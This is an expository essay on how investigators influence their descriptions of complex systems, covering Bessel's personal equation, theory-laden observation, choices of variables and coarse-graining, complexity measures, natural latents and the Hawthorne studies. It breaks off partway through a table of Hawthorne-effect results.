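# How investigators shape their descriptions of complex systems, and how to check for it

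## How an investigator can shape a description

A complex system is one with many interacting parts, such as an economy, an ecosystem, a brain or a large artificial neural network. Anyone who describes one has to decide where it ends, which quantities to measure and what to call the patterns they find. Those decisions affect the description, as do the investigator's expectations and the way many systems react to being studied. Philosophers, psychologists, astronomers and systems theorists have all encountered this problem and have developed a number of ways to detect and limit the investigator's influence.

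Astronomers found that observers can shape a description even when recording the time at which a star passes a wire, a task that seems to leave little room for it.

### The personal equation

In the 1790s, observers at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich timed stars by the "eye-and-ear" method. The observer watched a star drift across five vertical wires in the telescope while he listened to a clock that beat once a second. He noted the star's distance from a wire at the beats just before and after it crossed, and used the ratio of the two distances to estimate the fraction of a second at which it crossed. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, thought the method was accurate to about a tenth of a second. In January 1796 he dismissed his assistant, David Kinnebrook, whose times had become 0.8 seconds later than his own. The error was serious because the Greenwich clock depended on these observations,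 and longitude estimates depended on the clock.

Maskelyne blamed a bad habit. The German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, who learned of the affair from an 1816 article, thought the difference was probably involuntary, because Kinnebrook must have wanted to bring his times back into line with his employer's. Bessel then compared himself with other skilled observers and published the finding in 1823. *Constant differences* (Hoffmann, 2007) quotes the results from his reports and letters. On average, Walbeck recorded transits 1.04 seconds later than Bessel, and Argelander 1.22 seconds later. An indirect comparison, through Walbeck, put Struve 0.80 seconds later than Bessel.

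Observers of this class usually felt sure of their times to within a tenth of a second, or two tenths at most. Bessel had written in 1819 that an observer could train himself to judge transits correctly, and that he had taken pains to do so. He could not have found a constant delay in his own records, because it would shift every star's time by the same amount and leave the intervals between stars unchanged. He found the discrepancy only when he compared his times with another observer's, and even then he could not tell whose times were right. In July 1823 he wrote to Struve that he was certainly not observing correctly himself, that two of the other three were not either, and that each had as good a claim to be right as the others.

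Later astronomers called such differences the "personal equation", a phrase Bessel never used. Some remedies were simple. In 1821 the astronomer F. B. G. Nicolai pointed out that a constant delay does no harm as long as the same observer completes the series. According to Schaffer's *Astronomers Mark Time* (1988), managers at the big observatories eventually went much further, supervising observers closely, dividing up the labour and mechanising part of the observing.

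The Greenwich case is less clear than the lesson Bessel drew from it. Mollon and Perkins (1996), in *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796*, went back to the manuscript records and found that Kinnebrook's readings had become more scattered as well as late. The typical spread in his intervals between wires rose from 0.35 to 0.46 seconds in a year, against 0.27 for Maskelyne, and by late 1795 Kinnebrook was rounding most entries. His letters also show Maskelyne pressing him to meet a woman whom Kinnebrook believed he was supposed to marry. Kinnebrook declined, and lost his post within a fortnight. Mollon and Perkins think the official grounds for his dismissal were sound but may not have been the real reason. The evidence that good observers differ consistently therefore comes much more from Bessel's comparisons than from Kinnebrook's case.

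### Three routes into the description

Most complex systems, unlike stars, can react to the people studying them and to published predictions about them. Investigators can shape their descriptions of these systems in three ways, and a fix for one may not help with another.

Preconceptions, the assumptions an investigator holds before looking, affect what the investigator selects and names. Someone who suspects that food causes their headaches keeps a diary of meals. After a month, every entry may be accurate, but they have a list of suspicious foods and no record of how they slept. A second person with different suspicions can help by adding to the list of things to record, or by describing the same material separately so that the two can score how far they agree. The same approach works for the personal equation, although that was a habit of perception and involved no assumption about the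 stars.

An observer effect is a change in a system caused by observing or measuring it. For example, a head teacher who sits at the back of a classroom may see a better-prepared lesson than the pupils usually get. Sending a second head teacher would not help, because both would see the same lesson and agree about it. The school needs a less obtrusive way to observe lessons, or an estimate of how much they change when a visitor is present, perhaps from the pupils' written work on other days.

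Reflexivity occurs when a description becomes known within the system and changes it. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports that a beach is never crowded, and the following weekend it is packed. More careful observation would not have kept the report correct. The writer would have had to predict how readers would respond, or date the claim and go back to check. Reflexivity can also make a description truer. Krippendorff (1979), in *On Systems Thinking*, warned that people who pick a definition to suit a purpose tend to overlook that definitions "may become true as they are applied". For example, if a school labels some pupils slow and gives them easier work, those pupils may come to fit the label.

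### How far theory reaches into observation

Preconceptions can affect what an investigator chooses to record, as in the headache diary. Some philosophers think they also affect what the investigator sees. Hanson (1965), in *Patterns of Discovery*, first published in 1958, imagined Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the dawn together. Kepler held that the earth moves and the sun is fixed, and Tycho held the opposite. The same light reaches both men's eyes, and their sketches could look alike. Yet Tycho sees the sun beginning its daily circuit, while Kepler sees the horizon turning away from a stationary sun.

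Hanson thought that interpretation is part of seeing, rather than a separate step that two observers perform differently after seeing the same thing. When a line drawing of a cube flips, so that a viewer who saw it from below now sees it from above, the viewer does not first take in a neutral pattern and then interpret it. Seeing also involves knowledge. To see an object as an X-ray tube is to see that it would smash if dropped on stone. Hanson therefore called seeing a "theory-laden" undertaking.

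Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, extended the idea to whole scientific communities. He drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Bruner and Postman briefly displayed playing cards, some in the wrong colour. People who saw a black four of hearts reported an ordinary card. Kuhn suspected that something like a paradigm, the shared framework of a scientific field, is necessary for perception itself, and suggested that after a revolution scientists are "responding to a different world".

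But many observations have contradicted the observer's own theory, so theory does not fix what people see. Albert Michelson built his interferometer to measure the earth's speed through the aether, the medium in which physicists of his day thought light travelled. His design assumed the aether existed, yet the effect he expected did not appear. *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses this case and Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge. Millikan assumed that charge comes in fixed units, but his apparatus could well have produced numbers that contradicted this assumption. An assumption is a problem when it guarantees the result, which many assumptions do not do.

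Hanson's account allows for surprise. Someone who sees a thing as an X-ray tube expects it to behave like one, and if it doesn't, they may no longer be able to see it that way. In his chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, Kuhn reports that the card-viewers also learned to pick out the odd cards at first inspection once they had the extra categories.

*The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, Brewer and Lambert's review of the psychological evidence, concludes that theory strongly influences observation when the evidence is ambiguous or degraded, or calls for a difficult judgment. In one experiment, students who expected an iron ball to fall faster than a plastic one were more likely to report seeing results that fitted their view. For about fifty years after Galileo first looked at Saturn, astronomers with weak telescopes drew it with moons or handles rather than rings. But when a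 bright new star appeared in 1572, Tycho saw it, even though Aristotelian theory ruled out new stars. Most of the experiments tested people who were not scientists, so applying the results to laboratory work takes some extrapolation. Still, the finding is a concern for people who study complex systems, because their data are often noisy and open to several readings. Brewer and Lambert also find that theory has a very strong role in interpreting data, and studying complex systems requires a great deal of interpretation.

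Investigators can often correct for their own influence on a description by changing the instrument. Starting in 1875, the physicist Arthur Worthington drew the splashes of falling drops as neat, symmetrical figures. When he switched to photography in 1894, he saw irregular splashes. He then went back to his drawings and found that he had recorded irregular splashes all along but dismissed them as accidents.

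It also helps if the observation relies on a different theory from the one being tested. *Observation* (Kosso, 1998) suggests that this kind of independence can break the circle. Opponents can then accept the same measurements. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier disagreed completely about combustion, yet they ran the same test on gases and reported the same water levels. Priestley took the levels to measure phlogiston, a substance he believed burning things release, and Lavoisier took them to measure oxygen.

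### Putting the observer into the description

Bessel's successors wanted to keep the observer out of the result, but in the late 1960s a group of systems theorists proposed that the observer belongs in the description. They worked in cybernetics, which its founder Norbert Wiener described as the study of communication and control in animals and machines. In 1968 Heinz von Foerster organised a symposium for the new American Society for Cybernetics, where the anthropologist Margaret Mead gave a paper called "The Cybernetics of Cybernetics". She asked the society to look at itself as the kind of system its members studied. The movement that followed became known as second-order cybernetics.

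In *Second Order Cybernetics*, Glanville explains the reasoning with a thermostat. The switch turns on the heater, and the heater's warmth turns off the switch, so each acts on the other. People normally say that the switch controls the heater, but "controller" and "controlled" are roles that an observer assigns. Glanville applies the same reasoning to experimenters, who adjust the apparatus, watch, and adjust again until the behaviour of interest appears, and so form a loop with it. It seemed inconsistent to Glanville to describe the loop between switch and heater but leave out the one between observer and apparatus.

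In a definition listed in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Observer*, the biologist Humberto Maturana, with Francisco Varela, treats the observer as a system that can interact, through language, with its own states as if they represented its interactions with the world. Such a system can describe its own act of describing. Because observers are themselves systems, a general theory of systems has to cover them too.

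The thermostat example supports a narrower conclusion than Glanville draws from it. An observer does supply the word "controller", but that does not mean the temperature of the room depends on the observer. Glanville allows that the older cybernetics still works as a limiting case, where the link back from the observed system to the observer is weak enough to ignore. That link can be ignored for the stars over Greenwich but not for a classroom, so investigators need to find out how strong it is in each system.

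### Constructivist and realist readings

People who accept all this still disagree about what a description is. Constructivists hold that people build descriptions and keep the ones that work. Kordeš's *Participatory Position* (2005) replaces the quest for truth with a quest for "viable solutions", and objectivity with responsibility for one's world. The argument for this view is that we can compare a description only with other descriptions, never with the undescribed system. Bessel, for example, could only compare his four sets of times with each other, and had no way to rank them.

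Realists accept the predicament but reject the conclusion. They hold that a star crosses the wire at some moment whether or not anyone times it, so all four astronomers could be wrong. Davey, in *What Is Kuhn's Problem?*, says a realist account must explain how scientists can study a world "as articulated by a paradigm" and still observe a mind-independent world whose character stays the same. Kuhn's text partly supports both sides. He says outright that a revolution does not transport anyone to another planet, and he offers the "different world" as something "we may want to say", in so far as scientists reach the world only through what they see and do.

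Realists can ask why Walbeck's lag behind Bessel was so steady if there was no fact for the two men to differ about. A constructivist can answer that the steadiness is a pattern in the observations, and that a viable description has to fit it. Both reject descriptions that fail, but they disagree about what to conclude when two descriptions pass every available test. The realist suspects that there is more to find out or that the two differ only in wording, while the constructivist can accept both. A researcher can compare observers or use blinding (withholding information that could steer the result) without settling this disagreement.

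Neither reading implies that all descriptions are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of research on whether low-risk parents in the United States are safer giving birth at home or in hospital. Studies that report home births as less safe typically count deaths, which are rare in both places, and leave out caesareans and episiotomies, which are relatively common in hospitals. The choice of which harms to count affects which place is judged safer. But once researchers have decided to count caesareans, a study that miscounts them is wrong, whatever the researchers value. Since researchers make such choices, they should state them, and readers should ask whether another reasonable choice would reverse the conclusion.

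### Why complex systems make this harder

Bessel had one quantity to measure and could measure it again using the same stars. An economist or a neuroscientist studies a system with far more parts than anyone can record, so they have to choose what to describe, which gives their preconceptions more opportunity to affect the description.

Complex systems can also be usefully described at several levels. In Hanson's example, two biologists look at an amoeba. One sees a single cell, comparable to a liver cell except that it lives alone, while the other sees a whole animal that eats, excretes and moves about. No experiment decides between these views, yet they affect which questions and data each biologist considers relevant. Even a measurement of how ordered a system is can depend on the level at which the observer describes it.

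Investigators of complex systems also see few exact repetitions. Kordeš illustrates this with von Foerster's distinction between trivial and non-trivial machines. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input, so an investigator can learn everything about it by trying each input once. A non-trivial machine has internal states that depend on its history, so the same input may produce a different output later. With four inputs and four outputs, there are 4⁴, or 256, possible trivial machines. If the machine has 256 internal states, each with its own table of outputs, the number of possibilities rises to 4¹⁰²⁴, roughly 10⁶¹⁶.

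Trials alone cannot rule out 10⁶¹⁶ candidates for such a machine, so the investigator has to discard nearly all of them by assumption, and do much of this before the first observation. Kordeš concludes that analysing the machine is impossible. That seems too strong, since people predict many history-dependent things, from car batteries to dogs, by ignoring most of the possibilities.

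## Choosing the boundary, the variables and the level of detail

Choosing what to ignore is the first task in describing a complex system, because every later measurement depends on it. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby thought that this choice defines the system.

### A system as a list of variables

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, imagines an experimenter who pulls a 40-centimetre pendulum 30 degrees to one side, lets go, and records its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30°, 10° and −24°, where the minus sign means the far side. It seems that a pendulum at 10° will be at −24° a quarter of a second later. To check, the experimenter holds the pendulum at 10° and releases it. This time it has only reached 3° after a quarter of a second.

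The two results differ because the pendulum was already moving when it first passed 10°, but started from rest the second time. The angle alone does not determine what happens next. Adding the mass of the bob does not help, but adding the angular velocity gives each pair of values a single successor, as the experimenter wanted. In one of Ashby's exercises, a pendulum with angle x and velocity y has an angle of roughly ½(x − y) a second later. Starting from an angle of 10, it goes to 0 if its velocity is 10 and to 5 if its velocity is 0.

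The pendulum stayed the same while its description changed. Ashby concludes that a system is "a list of variables" that someone has decided to take into account. Pointing at a pendulum does not define the system, because a real pendulum also has a temperature, an electrical conductivity, chemical impurities, a film of moisture and endless other properties. Nobody studies all of these. Investigators start with those relevant to an interest they already have, and vary the list until their predictions work. A missing variable, such as a loose screw, can make predictions fail. For example, rats on what looked like the same diet behaved unpredictably until Gowland Hopkins discovered the importance of vitamins.

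Investigators choose the variables, but not every choice works. An experimenter who insists on describing a pendulum by its angle and mass will keep getting contradictory results. Sometimes the solution is to predict something else. Nobody can predict the next colour on a roulette wheel, but the probability of red stays at about a half, so a description that uses this probability as its variable can succeed.

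### Where the system ends and how often to look

In Ashby's scheme, an investigator predicts some quantities, the variables, and takes others, the parameters, as given from outside the system. The system's boundary separates the variables from the parameters, and moving it can change the forecast.

Another of his exercises concerns an economy in which a law raises wages every year by as many shillings as the price index exceeds 100. At the end of each year, the price index equals the wage rate at the start of that year. Wages and prices both begin at 110. Someone who treats prices as outside the system, fixed at 110, will predict wages of 120, 130, 140, 150 and 160 over the next five years. Someone who includes prices in the system will predict 120, 130, 150, 180 and 230, because each wage rise feeds into later prices. The two forecasts agree for the first two years, so a two-year study would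 not show that leaving prices out was wrong.

The time scale matters in a similar way. A 40-centimetre pendulum takes about 1.3 seconds to swing out and back, so readings taken every 1.3 seconds would show it hardly moving. Living systems often have several rhythms at once. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, describes daily, multi-day and seasonal patterns in measurements of photosynthetic activity in evergreen conifers. Botanists attribute them to different processes: the conversion of one pigment into another, changes in how much water the leaves hold, and a shifting ratio of chlorophyll to other pigments. A botanist who measured only at noon would miss the daily pattern.

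### Grouping states

After choosing the boundary, variables and time scale, an investigator usually groups many detailed states into fewer broad ones, which is called coarse-graining. For example, a doctor might record a temperature of 39.2°C as "fever". The choice of groups can determine whether a system appears to become more orderly or less.

The usual measure of disorder here is entropy, which expresses how uncertain an observer is about the system's state. If the states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

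H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and a state with probability zero adds nothing. An observer who is certain of the state has an entropy of 0. Two equally likely states give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits.

Suppose a coin lies in one of two boxes. It has four possible states: left box, heads; left box, tails; right box, heads; and right box, tails. At first their probabilities, in that order, are (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), so the coin is certainly in the left box but either face could be up. Later they are (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), so the coin is certainly heads up but could be in either box.

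One observer cares only about the box, and groups states 1 and 2 together and states 3 and 4 together. At first the groups have probabilities 1 and 0, so the entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. Later both have probability 1/2 and the entropy is ½ + ½ = 1 bit, so this observer sees disorder increase. A second observer cares only about the face, and groups states 1 and 3 together and states 2 and 4 together. For this observer, both groups begin with probability 1/2 and end with probabilities 1 and 0, so the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.

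| Grouping | Entropy at first | Entropy later |
|---|---|---|
| By box: {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| By face: {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Mixed: {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| No grouping: all four states | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Both observers are right, and each could calculate the other's figures and agree with them. The entropy of the full description always equals the entropy between the groups plus the average entropy within them, and here that total stays at 1 bit. A coarse description includes only the entropy between groups, so the observer who tracks the box sees uncertainty appear when entropy moves from within the groups to between them.

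### Whether a system organizes itself

Scientists often call a system self-organizing when its order increases without an outside agent imposing it. Flocks, ant colonies and economies are standard examples. Gershenson and Heylighen argue in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* that this label depends partly on the observer, because the observer decides what counts as a state.

They also use four states, whose probabilities change from (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3). In full detail, entropy rises from about 1.72 to 1.97 bits. With the first two states in one group and the last two in another, it falls slightly, from 1 to 0.97 bits. With the first and third in one group and the second and fourth in another, it rises from 0.72 to 1 bit. The system can therefore appear to organize or disorganize depending on the level of detail and on which states an observer groups together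 at a given level.

The choice of variables can have the same effect. Gershenson and Heylighen describe a simulated swarm that starts with motionless agents scattered at random. The agents then head for the centre at varying speeds, adjusting their movements to avoid collisions. Their positions become more concentrated, so the entropy of position falls. But their velocities were all zero at the start and now differ, so the entropy of velocity rises.

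Whether something counts as "organized" depends partly on the observer's purpose, because people usually mean that a structure serves some function, not just that it has low entropy. The cybernetician Stafford Beer gave the example of ice cream taken out of a freezer. To anyone who wants to eat it, the ice cream loses its organization as it melts. Beer pointed out that an observer could also say it gains order, because it comes into equilibrium with the room.

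The system's behaviour still limits what an observer can find. Gershenson and Heylighen give a test for systems that move between states with fixed probabilities. For each state, they add up the probabilities of moving into it from every state, including itself. If every total is 1, entropy cannot fall, whatever the starting point. If some totals are above 1, probability can build up in those states and entropy can fall. The observer chooses the states, but the transition probabilities then determine whether entropy can fall. Gershenson and Heylighen describe self-organization as "partially, but strongly, dependent on the observer", which seems right.

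The claim that any dynamical system is self-organizing from a suitable viewpoint goes too far. One example offered for it is a gas that spreads evenly through its container, which counts as self-organizing if the observer calls the even spread "ordered". If the term applies to every system, it is not much use for describing any particular one. Saying that the entropy of position fell is more informative, because anyone with the data can check it.

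They also suggest choosing the level of detail that makes the system's behaviour easiest to predict. In their formal version, this is the description with the least average uncertainty about the next state, given the present one. When that uncertainty is zero, every state has a single successor, as Ashby wanted. But an observer who puts every state into one group can predict the next group perfectly and learn nothing, so the rule only works once somebody has said which differences between states matter.

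### Complexity and the observer's models

The same difficulty arises in measuring complexity. Counting parts sensibly makes a car more complex than a bicycle, but it also makes a heap of sand more complex than either. Counting distinct kinds of part avoids that result but gives a Shakespeare play the same score as a long shopping list, because both use the same 26 letters. Standish uses these examples in *The importance of the observer in science* to argue that rival measures often correspond to different observers.

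His own measure depends on which descriptions an observer treats as equivalent. For strings of length s in an alphabet of N symbols, it is

C = s log₂ N − log₂ ω

where ω is the number of strings the observer regards as meaning the same thing. (Standish takes the limit as s grows.) There are 1,024 strings of ten 0s and 1s. To an observer who cares about every digit, each string is in a class of its own, so ω is 1 and the complexity is 10 bits. Another observer might see 1,000 of the strings as the same meaningless jumble. For that observer, a jumbled string has a complexity of only about 0.03 bits.

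This explains a well-known disagreement about randomness. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a string, is high for a random string because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Most people would call the same string simple because random strings look much alike to them. Standish thinks that observers who agree on the categories will agree on the complexity, and that complexity is meaningless without such agreement. He also expects there to be a natural choice of observer wherever the concept of complexity is useful.

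Examples from biology suggest that the natural choice of measure is not always obvious. Banerji, in *Existence of biological uncertainty principle*, collects measures that conflict with each other or with biologists' judgment. The plant *Psilotum nudum* has 3,000 times as much DNA as *Arabidopsis*, although biologists widely regard it as easier to understand. A lungfish has about 140 billion base pairs of DNA, compared with about 3.4 billion in a human. Humans have fewer protein-coding genes than rice, so they are less complex by that measure. Differences between observers may explain some of these conflicts, but the amount of DNA may just be a poor proxy for what biologists want to measure. Standish allows for such proxies. Anyone who reports that complexity has increased should therefore name the measure and say why it suits the question.

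Crutchfield (1994) argues in *The Calculi of Emergence* that what looks ordered, random or complex depends on how much data, memory and computing time an observer has, and even more on how the observer uses these resources. The class of models the observer considers can be "an overwhelming determinant" of the regularity they find.

One of his examples is a process with two hidden states, A and B, that moves to either with equal probability at each step. The observer sees only the symbol each move produces, which is 0 for a move from B to A and 1 for any other move. After a 0 the process must be in A, so the next symbol is certain to be 1. If a single 1 follows that 0, the process is equally likely to be in A or B, and the chance that the next symbol is 0 is 1/4. The chance is 1/3 after two 1s, 3/8 after three, and n/(2(n + 1)) after n, so it approaches 1/2 but never reaches it.

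Now suppose the observer considers only models in which the current state and the next symbol determine the following state. An exact model of this kind needs infinitely many states, one for each possible length of a run of 1s. An observer with room for only four states would have to group all runs of three or more and treat the remaining differences as noise. If the models can include a counter, one state and the counter are enough. Crutchfield thinks that new classes of model appear at this point, when the old class can fit the data only by adding more and more special cases. A model that keeps growing as the data grow is therefore a reason to try another kind of model.

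His approach puts two histories in the same state when they give the same probabilities for everything that follows. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, which develops the method, describes the result as the "unique maximally efficient model" of the process that produced the data. Once an observer has decided what to record, there is a best way to group the histories for prediction, though the observer may not have enough memory to use it.

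### Patterns that are there to find

Several of these authors emphasise what the observer contributes. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives the opposing case, although he also leaves the observer some freedom. He asks what makes a pattern real, and starts with pictures made of 900 dots. Each picture shows five black bars, formed by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along every row, and random noise has changed some of the dots.

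Listing every dot in such a picture takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, the rule for the bars plus a list of exceptions is shorter. For Dennett, a pattern exists in the data if some description is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". By the entropy formula, if a quarter of the dots are wrong, recording which ones takes about 0.81 bits per dot on average, or 730 bits in all, so using the bars still saves space. If half are wrong, recording them takes the full 900 bits, and using the bars saves nothing.

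This test does not depend on whether anyone notices the pattern. If someone rewrote the dots as a string of letters and digits, most people would see no pattern, but the shorter description would still exist. Dennett also answers the worry that people can see patterns in anything. He points out that astrologers see many patterns in events, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

Dennett nevertheless thinks that two observers may rightly use different patterns. Suppose Jones and Brown are betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a high error rate. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise and cuts the error rate to 5%, but works much harder on each prediction. Both win money, and Jones may win more because he has time to place more bets. Which pattern is better depends on how much money errors lose and how much work each prediction takes.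 Dennett extends this to interpretations of a person's beliefs. Two interpretations could both predict well in the long run but disagree about particular cases, with no further fact to settle which was right.

Conway's Game of Life shows why people accept a less exact description. It is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one rule about their neighbours. A five-cell shape called the glider reappears a little further along the diagonal every four steps. Although no cell moves, an observer who thinks in terms of gliders can predict the grid with far less work than one who computes every cell, but the prediction can fail if a glider hits something. Standish uses the same example to show that the observer adds the idea of a glider, which is not in the rules. That is compatible with Dennett's view, because anyone who adopts the idea saves work.

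McAllister objects that compression and successful prediction cannot separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any dataset can be split into any pattern you like and a remainder, and scientists routinely make such splits. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in the height of the sea surface. They attribute a bulge of about twenty kilometres at the equator to the earth's rotation, a difference of some 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka to gravity, and smaller variations to tides, currents and weather. How well a pattern compresses a dataset depends on what else affects the data, so a pattern with a genuine cause could compress one dataset well and another badly. McAllister concludes that all patterns have an equal claim to reality, because something in the world must have caused every component of the data.

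His argument shows that compression is an unreliable guide to causes, but it does not follow that every component has its own cause. A reading of 7 can be written as the sum of 1,000 and −993 even if nothing in the world contributed the 1,000. An arbitrary pattern also generally leaves a remainder that takes as long to describe as the original data. Investigators choosing a description have good reason to reject such a pattern, because it does not make the description shorter.

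A clever enough interpreter might be able to read almost any pattern into a system. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes measuring how difficult it is to interpret the system as having the pattern, which is a stricter test than Dennett's. A short program can do the interpreting if the pattern is well established, but if interpreting it takes a long list of special cases, the interpreter has probably supplied the pattern.

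### Translating one observer's variables into another's

If two observers may rightly use different descriptions, it would help to know when one description contains the other. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about this. Its two observers, Alice and Bob, might be people from different cultures or a human and an AI system. Each explains two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, using a latent variable, a quantity in the model that nobody observes directly. Alice's latent is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ.

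The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob divide the observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and assign the same probability to every combination of values.
- **Mediation.** Each latent accounts for the whole relationship between X₁ and X₂. Once Alice knows the value of Λᴬ, learning X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂, and the same holds for Bob and Λᴮ.

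Given these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ also satisfies a condition that Wentworth and Lorell call redundancy. Redundancy means that X₁ alone determines Λᴬ, and so does X₂ alone. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

Suppose Alice can work out her latent, Λᴬ, from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, yet both must still give the same value of Λᴬ. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so Bob's latent must determine Λᴬ. For the converse, suppose that any latent Bob might use determines Λᴬ. Bob could use X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, so X₁ must determine Λᴬ. The same argument applies to X₂.

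If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two carry the same information in different forms, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example of a natural latent. An observer can estimate it very precisely from any moderately large region, and regions that are not too close together are nearly independent once the observer knows the temperature.

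Most real cases are only approximate, and the theorem covers them too. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

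The guarantee has several limits. Many sets of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both X₁ and X₂ and accounts for everything that connects them. It also matters how an observer divides the data. You can learn little about a die's bias from one roll but a good deal from 500, so the bias is close to a natural latent only for large batches. Finally, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, so Alice and Bob still have to discover which of their words refer to the same latent.

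The theorem also does little to resolve the earlier disagreements. Brown predicts better than Jones, so the two do not assign the same probabilities. The observers of the coin in the boxes do not record the same things, and knowing which box the coin is in does not reveal which face is up. The theorem applies once people have agreed on what to observe and how to divide it up, and they often disagree about those choices.

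### Checking which conclusions survive

An investigator can find out how much a conclusion depends on these choices by changing some of them. One example is the conclusion that a swarm of insects became more ordered.

1. **Write down the choices.** The boundary might include the insects but leave out wind and predators. The variable is position, the time scale is one reading per second for ten minutes, and the groups are one-metre squares. The purpose is to find out whether the insects gather.
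2. **Redo the description under two rival groupings.** One should change the level of detail, for example by using three-metre squares. The other should cut across the original, as face cuts across box in the coin example. Here it could group the insects by speed and direction. Both should be groupings that someone with another purpose might actually use, and each should have a short rule, because a long list of special cases can produce almost any result.
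3. **Report which conclusions survive.** If the entropy of position falls with both sizes of square, the claim that the insects gathered has survived a change of detail. If the entropy of velocity rises, the claim that the swarm became more ordered has not survived.

An investigator who doubts the boundary can also move an outside quantity inside, as with prices in the wage forecast. The natural latent conditions suggest another check for a variable that is supposed to describe the whole system. The investigator can estimate it separately from two halves of the data, then test whether the estimates match and whether the halves are still related once the variable's value is known.

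A conclusion that holds under two alternative descriptions has passed only a modest test. There are 15 ways to group four states and 115,975 ways to group ten, and nobody will try them all. A conclusion that fails the test is not necessarily false. The investigator can report that the insects' positions became more ordered while their velocities became less ordered, which is more informative than the original claim.

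## Studying a system that reacts to being studied

Trying rival groupings will not catch every mistake about a swarm. If the insects bunched together because of the researcher's lamp, the data will show them gathering whatever size of square the researcher uses. The data are accurate, but they describe insects near a lamp. People can react in more ways than insects because they can also read what researchers publish.

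An observer effect and reflexivity can look alike in the results. Suppose a hospital sends inspectors to count how often staff clean their hands, and later publishes a ranking of the wards. If staff react to the inspectors (an observer effect), hand cleaning will rise while an inspector is on the ward and probably fall afterwards. If they react to the ranking (reflexivity), the change will start after publication and may reach wards that no inspector visited.

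The hospital could separate these reactions by tracking how much soap each ward uses. Comparing days with and without an inspector would show the effect of inspection. The hospital could find the effect of the table by publishing the rankings of some randomly chosen wards and withholding the rest.

### The Hawthorne lighting studies

The best-known example of an observer effect comes from the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric factory near Chicago that made telephone equipment. In 1924 the US National Research Council began experiments there to test whether better lighting made workers more productive. The workers were women in three departments, who mainly assembled relays (switches for telephone exchanges) and wound wire coils. Engineers varied the artificial light and recorded how many units the women completed.

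The original lamps gave 4 foot-candles of light. A foot-candle is roughly the light a candle casts on a surface one foot away. In the first two years the engineers raised the light as high as 36 foot-candles. For the last phase they moved the workers from one department into a room with blacked-out windows and lowered the light in steps from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4, which they kept for only one day. New lighting always began on a Monday, and the workers knew about each change.

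Textbooks later said that output at the Hawthorne plant rose with every change in lighting, even when the room got dimmer. Further experiments there, which ran until 1932 and varied rest breaks and working hours, seemed to confirm this. Many readers concluded that the workers were responding to the attention, and in 1953 a methodology textbook called this the "Hawthorne effect".

Nobody had properly analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and experts believed the records had been destroyed. Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston, and concluded in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009) that the remarkable patterns in the popular account were "entirely fictional".

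The first year does resemble the popular account. Output in all three rooms rose to about 10% above its starting level, then declined after the experiments paused in April. In the second round, however, the engineers changed the light in only one room. Output there peaked at around 20% above the starting level, but output in the other rooms also rose substantially. Output then fell in all three rooms over the summer, as it had the year before, so the earlier decline was probably seasonal.

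Levitt and List also looked at the days around each lighting change. Output jumped on the Mondays when new lighting began, but it jumped just as much on other Mondays, because Saturday output was always very low. Anyone who looked only at the days around lighting changes could easily have credited the experiment for the rise.

Levitt and List found some hints of a real effect. After they allowed for trends, weather and the amount of light, output was 3 to 4% higher while experiments were under way. But the difference disappeared when they compared only days from the same room, month and year. The attention may have raised output slowly, or something else may have raised it in the room where the experiments continued. Output also responded more to artificial light, which the workers knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight. But this effect was small, with a change of one standard deviation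 in artificial light raising output by less than 1%.

### How large the effect is elsewhere

Although the evidence from Hawthorne is weak, other studies have found evidence that people react to being observed. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure such effects, nearly all in health research. Twelve gave statistically significant evidence of some effect, and five clearly showed none.

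Fourteen of the studies had yes-or-no outcomes, and together they gave an odds ratio of 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). If half of a group would normally do something, this means that about 54% would do it when they took part in a study. The five randomised trials among the fourteen gave an odds ratio of only 1.06 (0.98 to 1.14), which is compatible with no effect.

Individual studies varied much more than these averages suggest:

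| Behaviour | Comparison group | Observed or questioned group |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care staff using hand rub when they should | 29% | 45% |
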